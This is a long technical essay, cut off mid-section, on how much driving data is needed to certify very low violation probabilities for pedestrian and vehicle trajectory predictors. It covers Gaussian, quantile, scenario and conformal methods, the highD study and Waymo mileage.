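The data came from highD, which Krajewski, Bock and colleagues (2018) describe in *The highD Dataset*. Their drone hovered beside motorways at six sites near Cologne and filmed about 420 metres of road at a time. Software traced 110,000 cars and trucks over a combined 45,000 km in 16.5 hours of video, with an average position error below 3 cm in each direction. Drivers could hardly see the drone, so it did not affect how they drove.

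The typical vehicle stayed in view for 13.6 seconds, long enough for one 10-second window but not two non-overlapping ones, so highD holds roughly 110,000 separate windows. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the expected number of violations across all of them is about 0.001 for a calibrated model, so highD is far too small to measure a rate that low. It can still show that a model is wrong, because even one violation would be very unlikely if δ were really that small.

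### How the test worked

Cheng and colleagues cut the recordings into 10-second trajectories, noted the positions and speeds of the surrounding cars, and split the trajectories into training and test sets. For each test trajectory, they looked for "equivalent scenarios" in the training set, meaning trajectories that stayed within 2 feet (61 cm) of it for the first 2 seconds and had similar surrounding traffic.

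The next 8 seconds of the matched trajectories supplied the data for fitting each model, and the fitted model supplied a confidence tube for the test car. If the test car left the tube within a 2-second replanning window, that was a violation. Over the whole test set, this gives the ratio

violations observed ÷ violations expected

where the expected number is δ times the number of test trajectories. As with the occurrence ratio, a value above 1 means over-confidence. An earlier draft by Cheng and colleagues reports similar trends with 1 or 3 seconds of history instead of 2.

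Because of the matching, the training data always contain cars that did what the test car has just done. In real traffic, a car also meets situations unlike any in the data, which usually makes the errors larger. An oracle also revealed which lane the test car would end up in, something a real predictor has to guess. The short window further improves the results because it excludes departures later in the 8 seconds. Cheng and colleagues therefore present their results as the best that each kind of model could achieve.

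The table lists the kinds of model considered, the lowest δ found in earlier planning research, and the paper's evidence on each. Only the Gaussian, quantile and scenario results come from recorded driving.

| Kind of model | Lowest δ in earlier planners | Evidence in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, or Gaussian noise added to a motion model | 0.001 | highD and synthetic points |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.05 | Inferred from the Gaussian result |
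| Noisy-rational (Boltzmann) model | 0.01 | Algebraic reduction to a Gaussian |
| Quantile regression | 0.05 | highD and synthetic points |
| Scenario optimisation | 0.01 | highD |
| Hidden Markov model | 0.01 | Synthetic points on a line |
| Generative model | None found | Calculation of sampling time |

### Gaussians and mixtures of Gaussians

The best-fit Gaussian gave roughly the right number of violations down to about δ = 0.01. Below that it became highly inaccurate.

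Errors of several orders of magnitude, like those reported, can come from a single violation. If the test set held 20,000 trajectories, for example, the expected number of violations at δ = 10⁻⁸ would be 0.0002, so one violation would be 5,000 times the expected number. That would be strong evidence that the true probability is well above 10⁻⁸, but it would give only a rough estimate of that probability.

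Mixtures of two, three and four Gaussians predicted violations at low δ no better than a single Gaussian. This may be partly because the oracle had already separated drivers who would change lanes from those who would not, which left less for the extra Gaussians to separate.

The tube that extended into the neighbouring lanes was drawn at 5σ. The published paper equates 5σ with a δ of about 10⁻⁷, and the earlier draft equates it with a δ below 10⁻⁶. For a two-dimensional ellipse, exp(−n²/2) gives a δ of 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at 5σ, and a δ of 10⁻⁷ would require 5.7σ. The tube was therefore probably too narrow for the published δ.

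Cheng and colleagues studied the shape of the distribution on its own by generating points in two dimensions, fitting a Gaussian to 10,000 of them, and testing it on 10 million more. The fit was accurate when the points were Gaussian. When they added uniform noise with a magnitude of 30% of the data range, violations were far rarer than expected, so the model was too cautious. With symmetric but non-uniform noise of the same size, violations were about ten times as frequent as expected. More training points did not improve the results.

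A wrong shape can thus cause an error in either direction. The synthetic test reproduces the kind of failure seen in the driving data, but its over-confidence was milder than the driving errors, which were several orders of magnitude.

Cheng and colleagues did not fit the noisy-rational model separately. This model gives each possible next position a probability proportional to exp(β × Q), where β is the model confidence and Q measures how good that position is for the driver. They argue that Q in their driving test reduces to the distance from the predicted position, which makes the model a Gaussian with the same faults. This is true only if Q falls with the square of the distance. If Q falls linearly, the probability falls as exp(−β × distance), which has a heavier tail than a Gaussian. If Q also included a reward for keeping clear of other cars, the distribution could have several peaks.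 The reduction applies to the version they describe, but richer versions remain untested.

### Tubes that assume no shape

Quantile regression estimates a tube that contains a chosen share of trajectories, whatever their distribution. Cheng and colleagues approximated it with the smallest convex tube (one without dents) that contains a fraction 1 − δ of the training trajectories. On highD, this did much better than the Gaussian for δ above 0.1, but it got worse quickly as δ fell.

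It fails because it has too few observations. With 200 matched trajectories, the tubes for δ = 0.001 and δ = 10⁻⁸ are identical, since both must contain all 200 and nothing in the data requires either to be larger. A new trajectory falls outside such a tube exactly when adding it to the set would make it a corner of the enlarged set. The probability of this is the average number of corners of the enlarged set divided by the number of trajectories in it.

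The same thing happens with ideal data. Cheng and colleagues computed convex regions from a million synthetic Gaussian points and tested them on 10 million more from the same distribution. The regions were accurate down to δ = 0.001 but quickly became unreliable below it. The smallest convex region containing a million Gaussian points in a plane has fewer than twenty corners on average, and a new point falls outside even this region with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁵, some 2,000 times the target of 10⁻⁸.

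Scenario optimisation also draws a convex tube, but a theorem gives δ instead of the engineer choosing it. The tube encloses the observed trajectories, and the δ holds for the next one, apart from a small certificate error α that allows for an unlucky sample. The theorem requires only that the trajectories are independent draws from one fixed distribution. Cheng and colleagues reached a δ of about 10⁻⁴ with 40,000 trajectories, and beyond that the computation became too heavy.

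In the tests on highD, δ ranged from 0.02 to 0.41. Test cars left the tubes in about 5% of cases, compared with an expected 14%. Scenario optimisation was therefore the only method in the study whose stated probabilities erred on the safe side for real drivers on average. It did so because its stated probabilities of violation were large. In one example, a car whose target lane was unknown had a 98.5% probability of being inside the tube 2, 4 and 6 seconds ahead. If δ were 1.5% in every 10-second window, there would be a violation about every 11 minutes. The 10⁻⁴ figure is a calculated bound, and the reported comparison with test cars does not extend below 0.02.

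### Hidden intentions and generated futures

Some planners first infer a hidden intention, such as whether another driver means to yield. If the guarantee depends on that inference, the inference has to be as certain as the guarantee. Cheng and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points on a line, drawn from two distributions representing two intentions. They fitted a Gaussian to each and, assuming that both sources were equally likely beforehand, used Bayes' rule to find where a new point's source could be identified with at most a 10⁻⁸ probability of error. This was impossible over a large part of the range when the points were Gaussian, and over all of it when they were uniform.

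For two Gaussians with the same standard deviation, the size of this zone depends on the distance between their means. If the means are d standard deviations apart, a point x standard deviations from the midpoint has odds of exp(d × x) in favour of the nearer Gaussian. Odds of 10⁸ to 1 require d × x = 18.4. With d = 4, the point must lie 4.6 standard deviations from the midpoint, and fewer than 1 in 200 drivers with that intention would reach that distance. With d = 6, the required distance is 3.1 standard deviations, and nearly half of them would reach it.

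This example makes the task look harder than it is, because it allows only one observation. A hidden Markov model accumulates evidence over several seconds as a driver brakes or drifts towards a lane marking. But successive observations of one car are closely related, so the evidence grows more slowly than it would if they were independent.

Part of the objection to generative models is that sampling is slow. Social-GAN, a predictor of pedestrian movement, takes about 0.05 seconds to generate one future. At that speed, the 100 samples needed for a δ of 0.01 take 5 seconds, and the 10⁸ needed for 10⁻⁸ take about 58 days. The main text of the paper gives "at least a day" instead. The difference comes from a faster model included in the earlier draft, Trajectron, which takes about 0.001 seconds per sample and would need about 28 hours.

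Ten thousand processors working in parallel would cut 58 days to about eight minutes, which is still far too slow for a planner. Cheng and colleagues also raise a problem that faster hardware would not solve. Generative adversarial networks, the family that includes Social-GAN, can fail to learn the true distribution even when their training score is almost perfect.

### From thousands of kilometres to trillions

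Cheng and colleagues also examined whether more data would make the quantile tubes reliable. They defined δ_min as the smallest δ at which

|log(expected violations ÷ observed violations)| ≤ 0.5

The paper does not give the base of the logarithm. The condition allows an error of a factor of about 1.6 if the logarithm is natural and 3.2 if it is base 10.

The smallest reliable δ, δ_min, was inversely proportional to the amount of training data, so doubling the data halved it. The fit had an r² of about 0.995, where 1 would be perfect, and the same trend appeared on different motorways. The synthetic points gave an r² of 0.979. The relation also agrees with a lower bound from learning theory that the paper cites. Extended to δ_min = 10⁻⁸, it implies a need for trillions of kilometres of recorded driving. For comparison, all the cars and trucks in the United States drove about 5 trillion km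 in 2018.

The quantile tubes worked well on highD only for δ above about 0.1, so the line extrapolates roughly seven powers of ten beyond the measurements. The r² of 0.995 describes the fit within the measured range and is not evidence that the fit holds outside it. The inverse relation is still plausible, because a method that learns a tail by counting needs some minimum number of rare cases, and collecting them takes ten times as much driving when δ falls by a factor of ten.

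The number of kilometres is much less certain than the inverse relation. Vehicles in highD averaged about 100 km/h, so a 10-second window covers about 280 metres. At δ = 10⁻⁸, the first violation would come after 10⁸ windows on average, or about 28 million km. A trillion kilometres is about 35,000 times that distance.

Part of that factor arises because an accurate tube takes more than one rare case. In the synthetic test, a million points were enough for δ = 0.001, and a thousand of those points should lie outside the region. Getting a thousand such cases at δ = 10⁻⁸ would take 100 billion windows, or 28 billion km of driving. The rest of the factor probably comes largely from the matching, because only a small part of the data comes from cars in nearly the same situation. A model that combined evidence from different situations might need far less driving, if drivers' rare behaviour is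 similar across them. It would still need either observations of rare events or an assumption about them.

### Other reasons for caution

The highD test does not fully separate errors caused by assuming the wrong distribution shape from errors caused by an imprecise fit. Values of δ as high as 0.41 in the scenario tests suggest that some test cars had only a few dozen matches. A Gaussian fitted to so few points looks over-confident even when the behaviour is Gaussian, because the estimate of σ is imprecise. With 30 matches, a new deviation exceeds five fitted standard deviations about 55 times as often as the Gaussian formula implies, compared with about 1.2 times as often with 1,000 matches.

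This imprecision could account for part of the reported error. How much depends on how widely the fitting pooled the data, which the two versions of the paper describe differently. In the earlier draft, Cheng and colleagues fitted a model to each test car's own matches, while the published version describes training on the matches of the whole test set together. The share matters in practice because more data would reduce only the error from an imprecise fit.

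Cheng and colleagues also argue that a neural network could only do worse, since they had already given each kind of model its best fit. This is true if the network receives the same information. Their matching used 2 seconds of movement and the surrounding traffic, but a network could also use indicator lights, brake lights or several minutes of earlier driving, which might make some apparently random swerves predictable. They give good evidence that motorway driving is not Gaussian, but they did not test whether another simple formula, such as the heavier-tailed Student's t distribution, would describe it.

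Errors in the recordings also matter at these frequencies. The highD software removes false detections with consistency checks and smooths every path, which could make a real swerve look smaller than it was. If one vehicle in 10,000 still had a badly wrong track, there would be 11 in the collection, and a violation count would include each as a real swerve.

Finally, the study covers one type of road under good conditions. Krajewski and colleagues recorded only in sunny, windless weather between 8 a.m. and 5 p.m., on motorways with two or three lanes in each direction, so the measurements don't cover rain, darkness, junctions or pedestrians. The recordings contain 5,600 complete lane changes, or about one for every twenty vehicles. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021), which extracts test scenarios from highD, notes that most of the traffic moves at higher speeds and that recordings of traffic jams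 would be useful.

Prediction is probably harder in towns. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) found that prediction errors fall into a low-error group and a high-error group. For a predictor called GRIP++, the high-error group made up 5.9% of cases in NGSIM, a collection of American traffic recordings best known for its motorways, and 32.6% in nuScenes, which records city driving. For a second predictor, FQA, the shares were 19.2% and 39.8%. *Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) also says larger deviations are to be expected at intersections, where drivers have several plausible options. If the models fail on motorways, there is little reason to expect the tails of their predicted distributions to be more accurate at busy junctions.

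### Later measurements

More than five years later, nobody appears to have published a replication of the highD test or a direct reply to it. Cheng (2021) repeated the study in a doctoral thesis, *Assuring Safety under Uncertainty in Learning-Based Control Systems*, and then proposed behavioural contracts, which limit what drivers may do instead of estimating how likely each action is.

*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (2025) is the closest thing to independent support. It compares each car's acceleration with a network's prediction from one step earlier and divides the error by the predicted standard deviation. It describes these scaled errors with a shifted power law in both human and automated driving, and concludes that Gaussian tails drastically underestimate extreme events. Far out in a power-law tail, each doubling of the error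 divides the probability of a still larger error by roughly the same factor, whereas in a Gaussian tail that factor keeps growing. However, the study covers acceleration at a single step, so its results do not translate directly into a violation rate for a confidence tube.

Recent tests of coverage have used much higher values of δ. Chugh and Dorn also used highD, but at δ = 10⁻⁴ their 2,747 test scenes would be expected to contain only about 0.3 violations. They found that an ensemble's regions were mostly a little too wide, which is compatible with the earlier result, since Cheng and colleagues also found Gaussians adequate for δ above 0.01. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) tested several methods on vehicles in nuScenes, using 1,000 random splits of the data. All reached the intended average coverage, but at δ =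 0.1, which is ten million times the target of 10⁻⁸.

A direct test at very low δ would also need more driving than a simple count of windows suggests. *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) examined motorway and city recordings and found that a predictor alternates between a state with small errors and one with large errors. The large-error state arises in dense traffic, when something blocks the view, or during abrupt manoeuvres, and lasts several time steps, so violations are likely to cluster. If one driver brakes hard and five others brake behind, the recording may contain six violations, but they provide much less evidence about how often such events occur than six separate incidents would.

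## How much data a bound on a rare event needs

The most direct way to bound δ is to freeze a predictor, run it on planning windows that weren't used to build it, and count how often people leave the predicted region. This requires no assumption about the shape of the tail, but it takes a great deal of driving.

### The rule of three

Suppose each window contains a violation with probability p, independently of the other windows. The probability that n windows pass without a violation is (1 − p)ⁿ. A long clean record would be very unlikely if p were large, so engineers who observe one can rule out every value of p for which

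(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ α

Here α is the certificate error, which allows for an unlucky sample. When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is very close to e^(−np), and the bound becomes

p ≤ ln(1/α) / n

For α = 0.05, ln(1/α) is 2.996. This gives the rule of three: if n independent trials produce no failures, p is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The 95% means that if p were above this bound, a test of n trials would have no failures at most one time in twenty.

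A bound of 10⁻⁸ therefore takes 3 × 10⁸ clean windows. At 10 seconds each, that is about 833,000 hours, or 83 million km at 100 km/h. Raising the confidence takes much less additional data than lowering δ, since reducing α from 5% to 0.1% only raises the distance to 192 million km.

A predictor that only just meets the target will nearly always fail this test. The chance of 3 × 10⁸ clean windows is 5% if p is exactly 10⁻⁸, and 74% if p is 10⁻⁹. To have a good chance of passing, the predictor has to be several times better than the target.

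### What one violation does to the bound

If the record contains one violation, the engineers have to include the probability of seeing exactly one:

(1 − p)ⁿ + np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ ≤ α

The 3 in the rule of three then becomes 4.74. The table gives the 95% bounds for this and larger counts.

| Violations observed | Bound on p from 3 × 10⁸ windows | Distance needed for a bound of 10⁻⁸, at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
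| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 83 million km |
| 1 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 132 million km |
| 2 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 175 million km |
| 5 | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 292 million km |
| 10 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 471 million km |

One violation raises the bound by more than half but leaves it usable. However, the engineers must decide how many violations to allow before they start. Suppose they plan a test of 83 million km with no violations, see one, and extend the test to 132 million km. A predictor with p = 10⁻⁸ can now pass with either no violations in the first 83 million km or only one in 132 million km, so its total chance of passing is about 7.6% instead of 5%.

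### One average rate or many separate ones

The 83 million km is far less than the trillions of kilometres that Cheng and colleagues projected from motorway data because it is for bounding a single average over all driving, whereas their projection is for tubes that are accurate in each closely matched situation.

An average is cheap to bound even when some windows are much riskier than others. If the windows have probabilities p₁ to pₙ, with average p̄, then

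(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ) ≤ (1 − p̄)ⁿ

The rule of three still holds for the average risk when risk varies between situations, because a clean record is no more likely under varying risks than under a constant risk with the same average. The bound applies to later driving only if the mix of situations stays the same.

But the average can be low even when one situation is dangerous. If roadworks appear in one window out of 10,000, and people there leave the tube with probability 10⁻⁴, roadworks add only 10⁻⁸ to the average. Showing that δ is below 10⁻⁸ within roadworks takes 3 × 10⁸ roadworks windows in which nobody leaves the tube, and collecting that many requires 833 billion km of ordinary driving.

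Covering many kinds of situation requires more data. With 1,000 equally common kinds, a separate bound for each requires 83 billion km in total. If the certificate error α is 5% for each kind, up to 50 of the 1,000 certificates could be wrong on average. Dividing α by 1,000 keeps the chance that at least one certificate is wrong below 5%, but raises the total to about 275 billion km.

Cheng and colleagues divided driving even more finely. Their 40,000 matched trajectories supported a δ of about 10⁻⁴, close to the 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ that the rule of three gives for a sample of that size with no failures. Their projection also includes the data for learning the tubes, whereas the 83 million km covers only testing an existing tube.

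An insurer estimating how many violations a fleet will have in a year needs only the average rate, but a planner that uses δ as the risk of its next manoeuvre needs a bound for that kind of situation.

### The lower bound from learning theory

Cheng and colleagues also argue that no other method could need less data, citing a theorem from *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning* by Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues (1989). The theorem concerns a program that learns a region from examples labelled "inside" or "outside". The number of examples the program needs depends partly on the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which measures how flexible the available regions are. This dimension is the size of the largest set of points that the regions can divide into inside and outside in every possible way. For rectangles in a plane with sides parallel to the axes,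 it is 4.

The original theorem has separate parameters for accuracy and confidence. Accuracy is the learned region's allowed error rate on new examples, and confidence is the allowed probability that learning produces a worse region. With δ for the first and α for the second, the number of examples N must satisfy

N ≥ c × [ ln(1/α)/δ + VCdim/δ ]

for some constant c. Apart from the constant, the first term is the rule of three. The second is the price of having to learn the region.

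Cheng and colleagues use δ for both parameters, so their first term is ln(1/δ)/δ. At δ = 10⁻⁸, this is about six times as large as it would be with α = 5%. The change also affects how they interpret the inverse relation between the smallest reliable δ and the amount of data, which they thought fit the theorem because the VC term dominates. In the original theorem, both terms are proportional to 1/δ when α is fixed, so the inverse relation would fit whichever term was larger. It is therefore not evidence of a large VC dimension.

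The theorem doesn't produce the trillions of kilometres by itself either. For α up to 1%, its explicit form is

N ≥ (VCdim − 1) / (32δ)

For the rectangles and δ = 10⁻⁸, this is 9.4 million windows, or 2.6 million km at 100 km/h. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the constant by a factor of 8/3, which raises the distance to 6.9 million km. Both distances are far below the 83 million km needed just to test a finished tube. The original formula gives a trillion kilometres only if the VC dimension exceeds a million, which is plausible for a large neural network but not for a simple tube. Devroye and Lugosi also show that learning takes many more examples when even the best available region makes errors.

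The proof of the 1989 theorem constructs a worst case that gives nearly all the probability to one common event and spreads the remaining 8δ over many rare ones. The possible regions are flexible enough that the correct region could contain any subset of the rare events, so a learner that observes one rare event learns nothing about the others. With too few examples, the learner often misses at least half of the rare events and can only guess whether each of those lies inside the region.

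Human movement is probably more orderly than the worst-case distribution. A driver who swerves round a fallen ladder moves much like one who swerves round a dog, so a recording of one helps to predict the other. An orderly distribution can need far less data than the worst case, as convex regions in a plane show. Their VC dimension is infinite, because a polygon can pick out any selection of points on a circle, so no finite sample is large enough to guarantee a low violation probability for every distribution. But if the points are Gaussian, a new point has only about a 2 × 10⁻⁵ probability of falling outside the smallest convex region that contains a million earlier ones.

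### Assumptions in place of data

A worst-case bound no longer applies once an assumption about the distribution rules out the worst cases. If deviations were Gaussian, a few thousand observations would be enough for a δ of 10⁻⁸. But the guarantee would be only as reliable as the Gaussian assumption, which does not hold for motorway driving.

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) makes this trade in a proposal for certifying AI systems. A public authority would set an acceptable failure probability, and a statistical tool called RoMA would check whether a system meets it. RoMA makes many small random changes to an input and records the network's highest confidence in a wrong answer each time. It tests whether these scores follow a normal distribution, transforms them if they don't, and calculates the failure probability from the normal curve. On small aircraft collision-avoidance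 networks, the results came within 1% of an exact calculation. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the normal assumption doesn't hold everywhere. A test of normality on a few thousand scores mostly examines the middle of the distribution, so it can't confirm a tail probability of 10⁻⁸.

Knowing a program's structure is a safer substitute for data. In *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) consider a safety monitor that always returns "safe" for inputs below 50. These make up 99.43% of inputs, and a logic solver can prove the result for all of them at once. Their tool then samples only the remaining 0.57%, where each run is about 176 times as informative. On programs with rare, concentrated failures, the tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

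The method requires the program's code and a known distribution of inputs. It can help with the robot's own software, but there is no such code for a pedestrian's behaviour. Engineers also can't sample rare human behaviour on demand. They can stage a swerve on a test track, but this won't show how often drivers swerve or how far they go when surprised.

### Windows that are not independent

The rule of three assumes that windows are independent, but violations in traffic are likely to cluster. If they come in bursts of five windows on average, the probability of seeing no burst in n windows is about e^(−np/5). A record without violations must then be five times as long to give the same bound on p, or 417 million km instead of 83 million.

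Overlapping windows from one car add almost no evidence, and errors can also be correlated across a fleet. If a thousand cars with the same software drive through the same snowstorm, their windows share a cause of error that is absent in good weather.

### Why aviation engineers gave up on counting

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) describes this difficulty for flight software. If the software is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a 10-hour flight, its mean time to failure is 10¹⁰ hours. Testing one copy until it fails would take more than a million years on average, and testing 10,000 copies at once until the first failure would still take 114 years.

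They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing each fault and extrapolating the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last fault alone would take about 340,000 years. For the six programs in the experiment, the time ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

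Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by another route. They start from an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without a failure, there is thus an even chance of one within the next t₀ hours. After 833,000 such hours, there is a 5% chance of a failure within the next 44,000. Only a prior belief based on strong evidence from elsewhere can improve these odds much.

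A repair made during a test can introduce a new fault, and there is no limit to how much worse that fault could be. Confidence in the repaired program therefore has to come from another long run without failures. Even when every repair works, progress slows, because testing finds the faults that cause frequent failures first. After 40 failures in one command and control system, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the estimate.

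These arguments don't necessarily make the driving target impossible. Converted to an hourly rate, a δ of 10⁻⁸ is about 36,000 times less strict than the aircraft requirement. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) reject the idea that their earlier paper set a fixed numerical limit. What testing can establish depends on the system and the evidence available. They note that fast computers now allow very long simulated tests, but that doubts about the test set-up then matter more. For human movement, the set-up includes a model of people, and the tail of that model may be as wrong as the predictor's.

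### How far driverless cars have driven

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the same statistics to road deaths. The American rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (443 million km) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. One death would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

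Showing an improvement can take many more miles. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below the human rate, it would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of proving that its rate was lower. If the rate were 5% lower, it would need 215 billion. Large improvements are easier to prove, and if the rate were 80% lower, a test of about 580 million miles that allowed up to two deaths would succeed 87% of the time.

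Driverless fleets have now reached the lower end of this range. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles (436 million km) with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026 and was adding about 50 million miles a quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). At that pace, it passed 275 million miles in July and had reached roughly 355 million (570 million km) by early December. Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* (2026) puts Tesla's total at more than 8 billion miles, but this isn't comparable because it counts driver assistance, in which a person supervises the car and can prevent a failure.

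Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion was that test driving could not prove safety before release. Waymo's total doesn't refute this, because Waymo collected most of its evidence while operating among the public.

There is already substantial evidence on injuries. El Español reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. That implies about 182 injury crashes, enough to estimate the rate to within about 15%. The 275-million-mile result for deaths applies only if there have been no deaths, and the published 95% reduction combines deaths with serious injuries.

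If the cars averaged 49 km/h, the total contains about 3.2 billion 10-second windows, ten times the number that the rule of three requires for 10⁻⁸. But Waymo's published figures count crashes, which don't measure δ because a crash can result from a sensor fault and most violations may cause no crash. Injury crashes alone come to about 6 × 10⁻⁸ per window. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports 797 crashes in six months of federal records, which count any physical contact. At 50 million miles a quarter, that is about twelve times the injury-crash rate.

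The 271.3 million miles also weren't all driven by one unchanged system. Asianet Newsable's *Waymo Opens Robotaxi Service in Las Vegas* (2026) describes a new vehicle with a sixth-generation driving system and a network that has grown to 14 cities, while the safety total covers five. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a safety engineers' mailing list, warns that every software update, perhaps weekly, could invalidate earlier experience. If weekly updates reset the count, Waymo would have about 45 million windows for each version. If none of them contained a violation, δ would be bounded at 7 × 10⁻⁸. Reaching 10⁻⁸ would take nearly seven weeks without a violation on the same version.

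A complete reset is too strict for predictions. Engineers can replay old recordings through a new predictor and count how often people would have left the regions it predicts, without driving the distance again. This works only if the engineers didn't use those recordings to build the new version and people would have moved the same way around a car that followed a different plan. Collision counts are harder to reuse because they depend on what the car does.

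Dividing the record by situation again leaves few events in each category. El Español reports 15 injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, where human drivers would have had about 404. That is a large improvement, but a count of 15 is compatible with a long-run average from 8 to 25. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo paused driverless freeway rides across the United States in November 2026, after repeated incidents in construction zones led California regulators to intervene. The favourable average over hundreds of millions of miles had not ruled out a problem in freeway construction zones.

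## Conformal prediction regions around a person's future path

Conformal prediction sets the width of the tube using the same kind of held-out recordings that engineers use to test an existing tube by counting violations. It makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, so it avoids the fault that made Gaussian tubes over-confident on motorways. It works with any predictor, although a poor predictor gets a wide tube.

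### From held-out errors to a radius

Robot planners usually use split conformal prediction, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) traces back to 2002. The method has four steps.

1. Engineers divide their recorded paths into two sets. They train a predictor on one set and then freeze it.
2. They run the predictor on the n paths in the other set, called the calibration set, and give each path a score that measures how wrong the prediction was.
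3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest as the radius r, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For each new person, the robot draws a tube of radius r around the predicted path.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, score a path by its largest error at any moment in the window:

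s = max over t of ‖predicted position at t − actual position at t‖

With this score, a person stays inside the tube for the whole window exactly when s ≤ r. For example, if n = 199 and δ = 0.05, then k = 190. If the 190th smallest score is 0.8 metres, the tube extends 0.8 metres in every direction from the predicted path.

The coverage theorem states that a new path stays inside the tube with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof needs only the ranking of the scores. Put the new path's score together with the n calibration scores. If nothing distinguishes the new path from the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking (ignoring ties), so

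P(new score ≤ k-th smallest calibration score) = k / (n + 1) ≥ 1 − δ

In the example, this is 190/200, or exactly 95%.

The condition that nothing distinguishes the new path is called exchangeability, which means that shuffling the n + 1 paths would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are exchangeable, but recordings of people often aren't. For example, a thousand overlapping windows from twenty pedestrians on one afternoon are not exchangeable with a window from a new pedestrian in another town, because the recorded windows resemble one another more than they resemble the new one.

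If exchangeability holds, the theorem applies to rare as well as ordinary behaviour. In the earlier worked example, where the fitted Gaussian made the 10⁻⁸ region far too narrow, conformal prediction would typically give about the correct radius, but only with data from 10⁸ walkers.

### Planning around the region

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments Using Conformal Prediction*, built these regions into a model predictive controller, which plans several steps ahead, carries out the first part of the plan and then replans. The regions come from paths collected beforehand. If the robot must stay at least b metres from a person, the controller keeps it at least b + r from the person's predicted position, where r is the region's radius. The robot is then at least b metres from the person whenever the person is within r of the predicted position.

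A single radius for the whole window is larger than the early steps need, because errors a few seconds ahead are much larger than errors a moment ahead. Engineers can instead calibrate a separate radius for each time step, so that the tube starts narrow and widens. But the guarantee for each radius then covers only its own step, so engineers have to divide δ among the steps and people in the window, as planners do with a collision limit. With one person and twenty steps, each step gets δ/20.

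A better choice of score avoids the division. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) divide each error by a typical error for that step and that person before taking the maximum. The tube can then widen over time, and a single ranking still covers every step. The theorem holds whatever typical errors the engineers choose, though a bad choice makes the tube wider than necessary. They also take the maximum over every prediction the robot makes during a run, so δ is the probability of any violation in the whole run, not just in one window.

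The guarantee also requires the controller to find a plan that stays outside the regions. If the regions block every route, the theorem doesn't specify what the robot should do. *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (Liang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence level automatically to keep a route open. This helps a robot that would otherwise freeze, but the designers no longer choose δ in advance.

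### How many paths a finite region needs

The radius exists only if the rank k is no larger than n, since the calibration set contains only n scores. This gives

(n + 1)(1 − δ) ≤ n, and therefore n ≥ 1/δ − 1

With too few calibration paths, the method sets the radius to infinity. The theorem still holds because the region contains every possible path, but the robot has no room to move. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) gets a finite radius by extrapolating from the largest scores, which reintroduces an assumption about the tail of the score distribution.

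The table gives the minimum number of calibration paths. The last column applies when engineers use the largest score as the radius and want 95% confidence in the resulting tube.

| δ for the window | One score per path | δ divided over 20 steps | One score, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19 | 399 | 59 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 1,999 | 299 |
| 0.001 | 999 | 19,999 | 2,995 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 2 billion | 300 million |

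A calibration set of all 110,000 vehicles in the highD motorway recordings would support a δ of about 9 × 10⁻⁶. A hundred million 10-second windows is far more than any such collection holds, but a large fleet could record that many. At its recent pace of about 45 million windows a week, Waymo would need a little over two weeks.

At the minimum sample size, the radius equals the largest score, so a single path sets the width of every tube. The largest error in 100 million windows might come from a driver who fell asleep, or from a tracking fault that shifted a car's recorded position 50 metres sideways. Engineers could remove the tracking fault, but if they remove extreme scores after looking at them, the ranking argument no longer holds. For it to hold, they would have to apply the same exclusion rule to new paths and count any path it excludes as a possible violation.

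### An unlucky calibration set

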